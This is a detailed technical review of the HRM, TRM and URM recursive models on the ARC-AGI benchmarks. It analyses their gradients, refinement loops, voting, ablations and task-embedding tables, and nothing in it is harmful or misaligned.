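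Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. In their account, the fast low-level network carries out detailed computations while the slow high-level network handles planning. Each high-level update gives the low-level state a new direction after it starts to settle. They call this hierarchical convergence, and intend it to prevent a common problem in recurrent networks, where the hidden state settles early and further updates barely change it.

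Jolicoeur-Martineau offers a simpler interpretation, in which $z_H$ is the current answer in vector form and $z_L$ is working memory. On Sudoku puzzles, the output layer turns $z_H$ into a proposed solution, but $z_L$ doesn't correspond to one. TRM adopts this view and renames the states $y$ (the answer) and $z$ (the working memory). It also replaces HRM's two networks with a single network $f$ that has just two layers:

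$$z \leftarrow f(z + y + e) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{(once)}$$

TRM runs this cycle three times per segment. The same weights can perform both updates because the sum includes the input $e$ only when the network updates $z$, so the presence of $e$ distinguishes the two updates.

URM goes further and keeps only one hidden state, $h$. Its four-layer network updates $h$ eight times per segment:

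$$h \leftarrow f(h + e) \quad \text{(eight times)}$$

This design closely follows the Universal Transformer, an earlier model that applies the same transformer layers repeatedly. Gao and colleagues add a short convolution to the part of each layer that would otherwise process positions separately. If $X$ contains the vectors at all positions, this part computes:

$$[G, U] = X W_{\text{up}}, \qquad Y = \sigma\big(W_{\text{conv}} * (\mathrm{SiLU}(G) \odot U)\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

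The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ expands each vector into two parts, $G$ and $U$. The function SiLU suppresses most negative values in $G$, and the result is multiplied by $U$ element by element, so $G$ controls how much of $U$ passes through. The convolution $W_{\text{conv}}$ then combines each position with one adjacent position in the sequence, $\sigma$ applies another nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{down}}$ restores the original width. The sequence follows the rows of the canvas, so the adjacent position is normally the next cell in the same row. Cells above and below are 30 positions away, so the model still needs attention to combine information from them.

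### Training one segment at a time

All three models learn through deep supervision, which means that the model receives a correction after every segment instead of only at the end. Let $s^m$ be the hidden state after segment $m$, $\hat{g}^m$ the output grid predicted at that point, and $g$ the correct output grid. Each segment computes

$$(s^m, \hat{g}^m) = \text{Model}(s^{m-1}, e; \theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}^m = \text{Loss}(\hat{g}^m, g)$$

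The training program changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}^m$, then passes $s^m$ to the next segment. It treats the starting state $s^{m-1}$ as a constant, so the update ignores how the weights affected that state in the previous segment.

This teaches the network to bring the answer closer to the correct grid from whatever state it receives. It also means a segment gets no direct credit for producing a state that would only help later. If the model does learn to work over several segments, each step has to improve the prediction.

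### HRM's one-step gradient

Within a segment, training has to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer would change with a small change in each weight. The usual method for recurrent networks works backwards through every update, which requires storing every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the number of updates. HRM avoids this growth with a shortcut based on fixed points.

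Suppose that repeated updates settle at a state $z^*$ that another update leaves unchanged. If $F$ is one complete update, then

$$z^* = F(z^*, \theta)$$

A change in the weights affects $z^*$ in two ways. It changes $F$ directly, and it also changes the state that goes into $F$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z^*}$$

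The matrix $J$ describes how strongly the next state depends on the current one. Solving for the gradient gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \cdots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

The path by which the state reached $z^*$ no longer appears, so there is no need to store it. This step requires $F$ to be continuously differentiable and $I - J$ to be invertible, and the series converges only if repeated multiplication by $J$ shrinks every vector towards zero. HRM then keeps only the first term of the series, $I$:

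$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

HRM applies this approximation to each of its two states. The gradient runs from the output layer through the last update of $z_H$ and the last update of $z_L$ to the input embedding. Training treats everything before those two updates as constant.

An example with a single number shows what can go wrong. Let the update be $z \leftarrow az + \theta$, with a fixed point at $\theta/(1-a)$. The true gradient of the fixed point with respect to $\theta$ is $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 when $a = 0.5$ and 10 when $a = 0.9$, but the one-step approximation always gives 1. The state also settles more slowly when $a$ is large. Starting from zero with $\theta = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, four updates bring it to only 3.4, while the fixed point is 10. The approximation has the right sign in this example, but in a network with many dimensions, the terms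 it leaves out can also change the gradient's direction.

The shortcut therefore assumes that the state has nearly settled and that the omitted terms matter little. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM's state has settled, because HRM makes only four updates before the two used to compute the gradient. Wang and colleagues support their case with a plot of how much the states change at each step, but the plotted model runs seven low-level steps in each of seven cycles, whereas their experiments use two steps in each of two cycles. Even in that model, the changes to $z_H$ stay well above zero.

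The count of four updates applies to the first segment. Later segments continue from earlier states, so they could start closer to a fixed point. But HRM often stops early during training, and on hard Sudoku puzzles it averages fewer than two segments. Much of its learning therefore probably happens before the state settles. Trained models also sometimes fail to stay at a fixed point, as discussed in a later section.

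### How TRM and URM replace it

TRM doesn't need a fixed point. It runs the first two of its three cycles without computing a gradient, then backpropagates through the whole last cycle. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), HRM computes its gradient from the last state of each module, while TRM also uses the low-level states that followed the previous high-level update. The first two cycles still help because deep supervision has trained the network to improve its answer with each cycle.

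Storing seven applications of the network takes more memory than storing two, but the benefit appears to be large. On Sudoku, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles with the full gradient and 56.5% with the one-step version. Gao and colleagues found a similar gain on ARC-AGI-1 with a small version of URM. The model solved 39.1% of tasks with its first answer when the last six of its eight updates counted for the gradient, and 22.5% when only the last one did. The standard URM also uses the last six.

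These results show that a one-step gradient trains the models poorly, but they don't show that fixed points are harmful. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried replacing TRM's updates with a fixed-point search, which was slower and generalised less well. But a model that does settle at a fixed point can evidently do about as well as TRM. *FPRM*, a later variant of TRM trained with a fixed-point solver, scores 47.5% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with TRM's published 44.6%, and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with TRM's 7.8%.

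### How deep the computation goes

The number of layers in the network says little about how much computation these models do, because they use each layer many times. One TRM cycle applies the network seven times (six updates of $z$ and one of $y$), so three cycles apply it 21 times. With two layers per application, a segment has 42 layer passes, and 16 segments have 672:

$$2 \times (6 + 1) \times 3 \times 16 = 672$$

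HRM has four layers in each network and two cycles of three applications, which gives

$$4 \times (2 + 1) \times 2 \times 16 = 384$$

For URM, the same calculation gives $4 \times 8 \times 16 = 512$. The table's last column gives the number of layer passes per segment that contribute to the gradient.

| Model | Layers per application | Applications per segment | Layer passes per segment | Layer passes in 16 segments | Passes with gradient, per segment |
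|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 4 | 6 | 24 | 384 | 8 |
| TRM | 2 | 21 | 42 | 672 | 14 |
| URM | 4 | 8 | 32 | 512 | 24 |

TRM passes its hidden state through 672 layers, but these are the same two layers applied repeatedly, whereas a conventional network would have separate weights for each layer. Any procedure TRM learns must therefore work by repeating those two layers. Each weight update backpropagates through at most 14 of the 672 layers.

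The figures for TRM follow the published description, which has six updates of $z$ per cycle. The public code that McGovern used to retrain the model had four, which makes 30 layer passes per segment and 480 in total. It is therefore unclear which version produced the published ARC scores.

### Deciding when to stop

Spending all 16 segments on every training pair would be slow, so the models also learn when to stop. In HRM, a small additional layer reads $z_H$ and estimates the value of halting, $\hat{Q}_{\text{halt}}$, and the value of continuing, $\hat{Q}_{\text{continue}}$. Training pushes these estimates towards two targets:

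$$G^m_{\text{halt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{g}^m = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad G^m_{\text{continue}} = \max\big(\hat{Q}^{m+1}_{\text{halt}},\ \hat{Q}^{m+1}_{\text{continue}}\big)$$

The value of halting thus estimates whether the current grid is completely right, and the value of continuing estimates how good the prospects will be one segment later. HRM moves on to another training pair when halting has the higher value. Occasionally it must run for a randomly chosen minimum number of segments, so that it also trains on longer runs.

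HRM has to run an extra segment each time to calculate the second target, which doubles the number of forward passes. TRM drops that target and learns only the probability that its current grid is right. It stops when this probability exceeds one half. The simplification made no significant difference to accuracy on Sudoku.

All three models can stop early only during training. At test time, they run the full 16 segments and take their answer from the last one, as Neri and colleagues confirm from the code. If a model reaches the correct grid after the fifth segment, it gets credit only if the grid is still correct after the sixteenth. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes the segments after HRM has reached a plausible Sudoku solution as essentially redundant.

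### Counting the votes

A trained model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the different candidate answers come from augmented versions of the query, each paired with its own task embedding. In the runs by Neri and colleagues, each query had about 920 versions on average after the code removed duplicates.

One version of task 0520fde7 might rotate the grids clockwise by 90 degrees and replace red with yellow. The grey column then becomes a row, and the correct answer has yellow cells at the top right and bottom right. If the model predicts this answer, the code rotates it back and changes yellow to red, which puts red cells in the two top corners. The code also reverses the changes made in every other version, then ranks the distinct predicted grids by how often each occurs. If two grids are equally common, the one with the higher average halting probability ranks higher.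 The two highest-ranked grids are the model's two attempts.

If the wrong predictions differ from version to version, the right grid can come first even when the model predicts it for only a small share of the versions. A solved task therefore doesn't mean that the model can apply the rule in every orientation and colouring.

### Scores on the public sets

The scores below are those that the developers of each model published. All of them are for the public evaluation sets, with transductive training.

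| Model | Network parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public set | ARC-AGI-2, public set | Answers per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 2 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 2 |
| URM | 14 million | 53.8% | 16.0% | 1 |

URM's figures count only its highest-ranked answer, so they understate its lead over the older models, HRM and TRM. When Gao and colleagues retrained those models and scored them the same way, HRM reached 34.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM reached 40.0%.

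The official TRM and URM code also gives partial credit. If a task has two queries and the model solves one, the task counts as half solved instead of failed. Since few ARC-AGI-1 tasks have more than one query, this can raise a score by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

Small differences on ARC-AGI-2 mean little, because each of the 120 tasks is worth about 0.8 points. When retrained, HRM scored 5.4% and TRM 4.6% with one answer allowed per task, which reverses their published order. McGovern's retrained TRM scored 10% with two answers allowed, against the published 7.8%, a difference McGovern attributes to chance in training. URM's lead is much larger than either of these differences.

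## Which parts of these systems produce their ARC scores?

HRM, TRM and URM each combine several things that could raise their scores: a recurrent network, a refinement loop, task embeddings, training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, augmentation and voting. Researchers estimate how much each one contributes by running ablations, in which they remove or change one part, keep the others and measure the score again. ARC Prize published ablations for HRM in August 2025. Four months later, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reported tests on a trained copy of TRM.

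Both groups traced much of the score to the models' training and voting methods, and less to the architecture HRM's developers emphasised. Recursion's own contribution is harder to determine because the available comparisons don't give recursive and ordinary networks the same data, parameters and computation.

### HRM's score on hidden tasks

ARC Prize first ran HRM on the semi-private sets, whose tasks the developers hadn't seen. HRM solved 32% of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. For the public ARC-AGI-1 set, the developers' paper reports 40.3%, which ARC Prize gives as 41%. The two semi-private runs cost $148.50 and $201, a lot for such a small model, because HRM had to train on the demonstrations before it could answer.

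The 9-point drop could mean that the developers had fitted their design to the public tasks, but it could also be chance. If each set is a random sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{400} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{100}} \approx 0.053$$

The drop is about 1.7 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 19 points. If HRM were equally good on both sets, chance would still produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in ten, so the drop isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty either, so even a real drop could have a cause other than overfitting.

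ARC Prize called the drop "on the high side of normal variation" and pointed out that an overfitted model could have collapsed to 10% or less. The 95% interval for the hidden score alone, about 23% to 41%, excludes such a collapse, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out moderate overfitting.

The ARC-AGI-2 sets match in difficulty, which makes HRM's drop from 5% to 2% easier to interpret. But the drop is only from about six solved tasks to two or three, which could easily be due to chance.

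### The two-level design

HRM's developers, Wang and colleagues, credited its architecture for its ARC scores. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size on the same data, and reported that switching to HRM's hierarchical framework and adaptive stopping more than doubled performance. On ARC-AGI-1, the score rose from 21.0% to 40.3%, which is slightly less than double, and the comparison changed at least two things at once.

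ARC Prize replaced HRM's network with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the pipeline, including the refinement loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level when the loop ran for a single segment. HRM was ahead with more segments, but its lead shrank as the number grew further.

The networks had the same number of parameters, but HRM used more computation, which may explain part of its lead. ARC Prize also varied the number of high-level and low-level steps. HRM uses two of each, and using more or fewer lowered the score.

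Jolicoeur-Martineau, who developed TRM, reports that in ARC Prize's results, hierarchical recursion raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision over several segments raised it from 19% to 39%. The 19% is close to the 21.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for their ordinary transformer. This suggests that their transformer ran without the refinement loop, and that most of the near-doubling came from the loop.

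*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a later study of HRM's internal workings, provides similar evidence from Sudoku, where a baseline with roughly the same number of parameters solved more puzzles than HRM.

Jolicoeur-Martineau replied that recursion within a segment had contributed little because HRM did it badly, and that a better design could make it help much more. The evidence for TRM's design choices comes mostly from Sudoku. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku test puzzles when it had separate states for the answer and the working memory, and 71.9% when it had a single state. Using one network instead of two raised the score from 82.4% to 87.4%.

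Sudoku results don't reliably predict ARC results, however. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention with a simpler mechanism, the Sudoku score rose from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the ARC-AGI-1 score fell from 44.6% to 29.6%.

A model does not need separate hidden states to do well on ARC. URM has only one and scores higher than TRM. The model in *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) also has a single state, and it replaces the fixed order of updates with a random choice between two layers at every step. It solved 47.4% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks within two attempts, using 7 million parameters, the same number as TRM.

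This result shows that a model can reach TRM's score without a hierarchy or a planned sequence of updates. It isn't good evidence that random order is better than TRM's fixed order, because the error range that Mohamud and Ravanelli report covers repeated evaluations of one trained model. A second training run could differ by more.

### What the refinement loop contributes

In ARC Prize's experiments, the refinement loop affected HRM's score more than any other architectural feature. Allowing a second segment raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the one-segment score. Using the learned stopping rule instead of always running 16 segments changed the score by only a few points.

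In those runs, models trained with more segments also used more at test time. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 segments and tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With one segment at test time, it scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one segment. Adding segments at test time improved the score by less than that. So the loop helps mainly by training a better network, which keeps much of the benefit even when it answers without refining.

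Why deep supervision has this effect isn't settled. Wang and colleagues describe it as a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. This fits what Mohamud and Ravanelli found when they trained their model without deep supervision. It memorised the Sudoku training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

Roye-Azar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a TRM checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) that ARC Prize had released for verification. They scored the model's answer after each recursion step on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The model solved 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth and last, so it reached 94% of its final accuracy in one step. Running it for more steps than in training changed nothing. They concluded that TRM behaves at test time more like a single-pass system with some correction than like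 a deep multi-step reasoner.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, it's unclear how much computation one step contained. Roye-Azar and colleagues count four steps in this checkpoint and six in the original paper's strongest model, and those numbers match the updates of $z$ within one TRM cycle, not the 16 segments. If the other cycles and segments ran as usual, the "first step" already included a lot of recursion. Second, Roye-Azar and colleagues used the full vote over 1,000 versions at every step. Extra steps could help the model solve many more versions of a query without changing which grid wins the vote.

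Mohamud and Ravanelli's test doesn't have the first problem. They ran their trained model for 2 segments instead of 32, which cut the number of layer applications from 480 to 30, and its score fell only from 47.4% to 45.8%. Thirty layers is still a fairly deep network by ordinary standards, so these results call into question only the value of the several hundred layer applications after that.

In the original HRM paper, Wang and colleagues found that running more segments at test time helped on Sudoku but brought minimal gains on ARC. They attributed the difference to ARC solutions generally needing only a few transformations.

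### Recursion compared with ordinary depth

While developing URM, Gao and colleagues tested whether recursion is better than stacking more layers. They trained 19 ordinary transformers of different depths and widths on ARC-AGI-1 and compared them with looped ones, which apply the same few layers eight times. The best ordinary transformer, with 32 separate layers, solved 23.75% of tasks with its first answer. A four-layer looped transformer solved 40.0% with the same computation per pass and one-eighth of the parameters. A two-layer looped transformer solved 36.25% with half the computation.

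This evidence for recursion is weaker than it looks because the ordinary transformers did surprisingly badly, even though the computation was matched and the parameter counts favoured the ordinary network. One with eight layers of width 512, about the size of HRM, solved only 8.5% of tasks. Wang and colleagues got 21.0% from an ordinary transformer of that size, and ARC Prize got within about 5 points of HRM by putting one in the refinement loop. Those two scores allow two answers per query, but a second answer is unlikely to account for such large gaps.

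One of the largest networks in Gao and colleagues' comparison solved no tasks with its first answer and 6.5% within ten answers, which looks like a training failure. Their setup largely followed that of HRM and TRM, which may not suit deep ordinary networks. The true advantage of recursion is therefore probably smaller than the 16 points they found.

Gao and colleagues' ablations of URM show how much other details matter. The full model solved 53.8% of tasks with its first answer. Without the short convolution, which mixes each position with an adjacent one, it solved 45.3%. Without truncated backpropagation, which leaves the first two loops out of the gradient, the reported score is 40.0%. But the scores reported for this version match those of the plain four-layer looped transformer at every number of answers allowed, so they seem to describe a model without either addition. Gao and colleagues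 also measured 40.0% for TRM, which would mean that URM's whole lead over TRM comes from the two additions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gain from the convolution to nonlinearity, which lets a network compute more than weighted sums. To support this, they weakened URM's nonlinear parts one after another. The score fell to 29.75% when they replaced the gated activation function with a simpler one, to 28.63% with a still simpler one, and to 2% when they removed the softmax from attention.

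Attention uses softmax to concentrate on relevant positions, so a transformer would probably fail at almost any task without it. The convolution could also help simply because it gives each cell information directly from a neighbour in its row, and ARC puzzles are full of lines, shapes and borders.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde (writing as mvakde), challenges the role of recursion more directly. Vakde trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM, which took around three days to train on four data-centre chips. Like TRM, the model trains on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, uses task embeddings and augmentation, and submits the two most common answers, but it has no refinement loop or repeated layers.

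Vakde concludes that there are too few ablations to support the enthusiasm for recursion, and that its only confirmed benefit is allowing more computation without moving more data in memory. The criticism extends to ARC Prize, which had made refinement loops its theme of the year and wrote in its December review of the 2025 competition that "refinement is intelligence" (ARC Prize, 2025).

The 44% shows that a model can reach TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 without looping its hidden state. Repeated computation may still matter, though, because this transformer writes its answer one cell at a time, taking the earlier cells into account. A ten-by-ten output therefore takes at least a hundred passes through the network. TRM predicts all the cells at once, so it has to coordinate them in its hidden state. The transformer's partly written answer may provide some of what TRM gets from recursion.

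Vakde also trained on a broader mix of data, which included ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Some of those tasks come from the first version of ARC, so combining the datasets carelessly could put answers to the public evaluation tasks in the training data. Vakde had warned about this in an earlier post and mentions filtering for tasks taken from other datasets.

| Comparison on ARC-AGI-1 | Recursive model | Ordinary transformer | What wasn't matched |
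|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two answers | 40.3% (HRM) | 21.0% | HRM also had adaptive stopping and used more computation |
| ARC Prize, two answers | about 41% (HRM) | within about 5 points | HRM used more computation |
| Gao and colleagues, one answer | 40.0% (four layers, looped) | 23.75% | The ordinary network had eight times the parameters |
| mvakde, two answers | 44.6% (TRM, published) | 44% | TRM took far more training; data, positions and output method also differed |

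These comparisons suggest that recursion uses a small number of weights efficiently but isn't required for scores in the 40s. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of looped models, is somewhat more favourable to recursion. It finds support in the literature for recurrence as a useful built-in assumption for iterative abstraction, but says that successful scaling at test time also depends on stable updates and useful feedback at intermediate steps, not just the number of loops.

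Vakde's own ablations suggest that the score depends heavily on how the model represents a task. The transformer gives each cell a three-dimensional position, with the input grid in one plane and the output grid in another, so that corresponding cells line up. When Vakde replaced this with positions along a single line, the score fell from 44% to 24%. Removing the task embedding had an equally large effect.

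Vakde first gave a different explanation in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, suggesting that an earlier four-layer version, which solved 27.5%, worked because it learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs. The later model dropped input prediction and did at least as well.

### Augmentation and voting

Roye-Azar and colleagues measured the effect of voting by running TRM, a 7-million-parameter network, once on each original query, then again with the full vote over 1,000 augmented versions. With one final answer per query, the model solved 29.25% of tasks without voting and 40.00% with it. Voting therefore accounts for 10.75 points (43 of the 400 tasks), a little over a quarter of the score, and the single pass accounts for the rest.

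ARC Prize, by contrast, described the effect of test-time augmentation as limited. The two findings are compatible because ARC Prize reduced the number of votes, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed voting altogether. Most of the benefit could come from the first few dozen votes.

ARC Prize's other results fit this explanation. HRM did nearly as well when trained on 300 versions of each task as on the 1,000 its developers used, and with 30 it came within 4% of the best score. HRM can answer only the versions of a query that it has trained on, so the model trained on 30 versions had at most 30 votes. Models trained on more versions lost less when ARC Prize reduced the number of votes, which suggests that augmentation helps more during training than in the final vote.

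Voting also misses many correct grids that the models produce. When Gao and colleagues retrained TRM, its top-ranked answer was right on 40.0% of tasks, but the right grid was among 1,000 answers on 64.4%. For URM, the figures were 53.8% and 85.1%. They take this as a sign that refinement produces a rich set of candidates.

It can equally be a sign of unreliability. If a model had reliably learned a rule, it should produce the same grid for nearly every version of the query, and the right answer shouldn't rank low. On many tasks, these models seem to have learned something that works for only a few orientations and colourings.

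Roye-Azar and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they trained two new TRMs for 2,500 steps, about 0.3% of the normal schedule. The model trained without augmentation solved 0.38% of tasks, whether they counted only its top answer or any of its 1,000 answers. The model trained with heavy augmentation solved none with its top answer, but its 1,000 answers included the correct grid for 1.63% of tasks. These percentages represent only a handful of tasks, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models.

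### Two meanings of memorising

HRM's usual training set contains 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize removed the other 560 and trained HRM only on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. It still solved 31%, compared with 41% with the full set. ARC Prize concluded that learning from other tasks has limited benefits, and that HRM gets most of its score by "memorizing solutions" to the tasks it is tested on.

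The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because a loss of 10 points is about a quarter of the score. Training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could also still help the model solve others, as ARC Prize acknowledges. ARC Prize expected HRM to solve about 21% of the tasks if it was trained on each one separately, as the earlier system CompressARC was, and Vakde's transformer dropped to 20% under that condition.

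The word "memorizing" can also mislead, because it has two meanings here. The first is storing the answers to the queries. HRM can't have done this for the evaluation tasks, because their query outputs were never in its training data. Wang and colleagues write that they included the query inputs, but training can't correct the model's answer without an output to compare it with. ARC Prize says the procedure involves no data leakage.

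The second meaning, and the one ARC Prize intends, is fitting a task's rule into the weights. ARC Prize compares training on a task's demonstrations to writing a program for that task, with gradient descent producing the program and the weights storing it.

Memorising in this second sense involves some generalisation. In task 0520fde7, where the answer marks the cells that are blue in both panels, the query's output differs from all three demonstrated outputs. A model that had stored only those three grids would get the query wrong. A model that gets it right must have learned something that at least agrees with the overlap rule on this new grid. It hasn't looked up an answer, though it may have needed thousands of training passes to learn this and may be unable to learn another rule without more training.

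Critics accused Vakde of "training on test", a phrase that conflates training on test inputs with training on test outputs. Vakde replied that the phrase refers to the outputs, which stayed hidden, and that test inputs are fair to train on because solvers always receive them. Vakde accepted a related criticism, that training on all the test tasks at once is unrealistic, because a person solving the first ARC puzzle gets no help from the demonstrations of the other 399.

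Roye-Azar and colleagues also reject the idea that TRM's answers leaked into its training, but their reason, that the evaluation tasks' identifiers don't overlap with the training identifiers, is wrong. The evaluation identifiers must appear in training, because otherwise their embeddings would contain nothing about the tasks. The evaluation tasks' query outputs do not appear in training.

### What the blank-label test shows

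Roye-Azar and colleagues tested TRM's dependence on those identifiers by replacing them on the 400 evaluation tasks, while keeping the usual 1,000 versions and vote. The model solved 40% of the tasks with the correct identifiers. It solved none when every task had the same blank identifier or when tasks had random identifiers from other tasks.

They suggest that TRM may work like a "neural hash map", in which the identifier is a key that retrieves a stored program for the task and the small recursive network runs that program. They call this a hypothesis because they tested only the model's answers and didn't examine its hidden states.

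Any model built like TRM should score zero when given a blank task identifier, however well it reasons. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the task embedding is the only connection between the demonstrations and the query. With a blank identifier, the model sees one input grid and has no information about how to transform it. The drop to zero therefore doesn't prove that TRM looks up its answers instead of reasoning.

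With a random identifier, the model receives the rule of a different puzzle, so its answer would count as wrong even if it applied that rule perfectly. It would be more informative to compare the output with what the other puzzle's rule would give. A match would show that the network can apply a rule to grids it has never seen with that rule, whereas a meaningless output would suggest that each rule works only on its own kind of grid.

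Models without recursion show the same drop to zero. *RoSeViT* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer solved 77.9% of held-out pairs from its training tasks, but none when the researchers set its task token to zero. The drop is therefore not evidence about recursive reasoning in particular.

Vakde's ablation complicates the matter, because that transformer still solved 24% of tasks without a task embedding. However, Vakde trained the network without an embedding from the start, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues removed the identifier from a network that had learned to depend on it. Vakde's network doesn't receive the demonstrations alongside the query either, so it must identify the applicable rule some other way.

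The network most likely identifies the task from the query itself. Two panels separated by a grey column look much like the demonstration inputs of task 0520fde7, on which the network has trained, and unlike those of most other tasks. For about a quarter of the public evaluation tasks, a network can apparently recognise the puzzle this way and apply a rule already fitted into its weights.

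## What do the learned task embeddings store?

HRM, TRM and URM store what they learn about a task's rule in the task's embeddings or the network's weights. An embedding could be an arbitrary label for a rule stored in the weights, or it could describe the rule in a form that the network can carry out. If it is a description, the network needs only a new embedding to apply a new task's rule. Experiments from 2026 suggest that embeddings act partly as labels and partly as descriptions, and that the balance depends on how a model organises them.

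### The size of the table

The embeddings form a table, with a row of 512 numbers for each version of each task. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, count 875,617 rows for TRM on ARC-AGI-1, or about 912 for each of the 960 tasks. The table therefore contains

$$875{,}617 \times 512 = 448{,}315{,}904$$

learned parameters. TRM's network has 6,830,082, so the table is about 66 times as large. Neri and colleagues found nearly the same number, 448.7 million, in their own copy of the code. For ARC-AGI-2, the table grows to about 610 million.

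Published model sizes exclude the embedding table partly because it is sparse, meaning that each prediction uses only one row. The table also grows with the number of tasks, which makes it look more like stored data than part of the model. But its values are trained just as the network's weights are, and the model can't answer without them.

TRM is much larger when the embedding table is counted, and McGovern calls it "more a 500M+ parameter model than a 7M parameter model". This changes some comparisons with other models. TRM's network is a quarter of the size of HRM's, but by Neri and colleagues' count, the two models have 456 million and 476 million parameters in total, a difference of 4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that TRM outscores language models such as DeepSeek R1 with less than 0.01% of their parameters. That is true of the network alone, but with the table, TRM has about 0.07%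 of R1's 671 billion parameters.

Each embedding row could in principle store the demonstrated outputs outright. A row's 512 numbers, at 32 bits each, hold more than 16,000 bits, while three ten-by-ten output grids contain about 1,000, and a row trains on only about four pairs on average. A model's success on its training pairs is therefore no evidence that it has learned a rule, and McGovern found that TRM fits those pairs far better than it answers held-out queries.

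### Narrowing and splitting the table

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this memory the models need. They trained TRM on the demonstration pairs of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and tested it on the same tasks' queries. They kept the training runs short to save computation. In the first experiment, they gave each version fewer than 512 numbers and let the model expand them to full width.

| Numbers stored per version | Solved within two answers | Right grid among 1,000 answers |
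|---|---|---|
| 512 | 49.8% | 71.8% |
| 128 | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| 64 | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 38.3% | 55.9% |

Accuracy falls slowly as the embedding rows shrink. With eight numbers per version instead of 512, the model keeps about three quarters of its score, so most of the score doesn't depend on the full width. Eight numbers are enough for a label and might be enough for a short description of a rule, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two the embeddings store.

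The original table also doesn't encode how the versions of a task are related, so the model has to learn the row for each rotated or recoloured version from scratch. McGovern compared embeddings by the angle between them and found that versions of one task were about as far apart as different tasks. The versions of a task therefore don't form a tight cluster, though they may still share a small component that the network can pick out.

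McGovern tried to fix this by splitting TRM's embedding into one part for the task, one for the rotation or reflection, and one for the recolouring, but the model did worse. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of combining the parts. First-choice accuracy fell only slightly, but the right grid appeared among 1,000 answers about 7 percentage points less often than with the full table. For 19 tasks, the right grid appeared with the full table but with none of the split designs, and the researchers found nothing that those tasks had in common.

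The researchers tested whether the splitting itself caused the loss by using three separate tables whose rows are added together. The nine colours other than black can be rearranged in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways, so the colour table can be very large. In half of the runs, the researchers allowed only a fixed pool of 1,000 rearrangements.

| Design | Recolourings allowed | Solved within two answers | Right grid among 1,000 answers |
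|---|---|---|---|
| One row per version | All 362,880 | 49.8% | 71.8% |
| One row per version | Pool of 1,000 | 52.1% | 71.3% |
| Three tables, added | All 362,880 | 52.3% | 71.0% |
| Three tables, added | Pool of 1,000 | 45.5% | 62.2% |

The pool barely affected the original design, so the tasks hadn't become harder. It hurt only the split design, whose colour table had shrunk to 1,000 rows. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the split designs do worse largely because they lack capacity.

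The designs that use a pool of recolourings seem to lack room to store information about individual versions of a task. When all recolourings are allowed, few versions share the same one, so a row of the colour table can hold information about one particular version of one task. With the pool, hundreds of versions share each row. Even so, the smallest design did surprisingly well, solving 45.5% of the tasks with about 1,400 rows (400 tasks, eight orientations and 1,000 recolourings) instead of several hundred thousand.

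### A shared description plus a small private row

Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call a compositional sparse embedding, or CoSE. Every version of task $i$ uses the same task vector $p_i$. A vector $u_g$ represents the orientation $g$, and $c_\pi$ represents the recolouring $\pi$:

$$c_\pi = [\,s \mid C_{\pi(1)} \mid C_{\pi(2)} \mid \cdots \mid C_{\pi(9)}\,]$$

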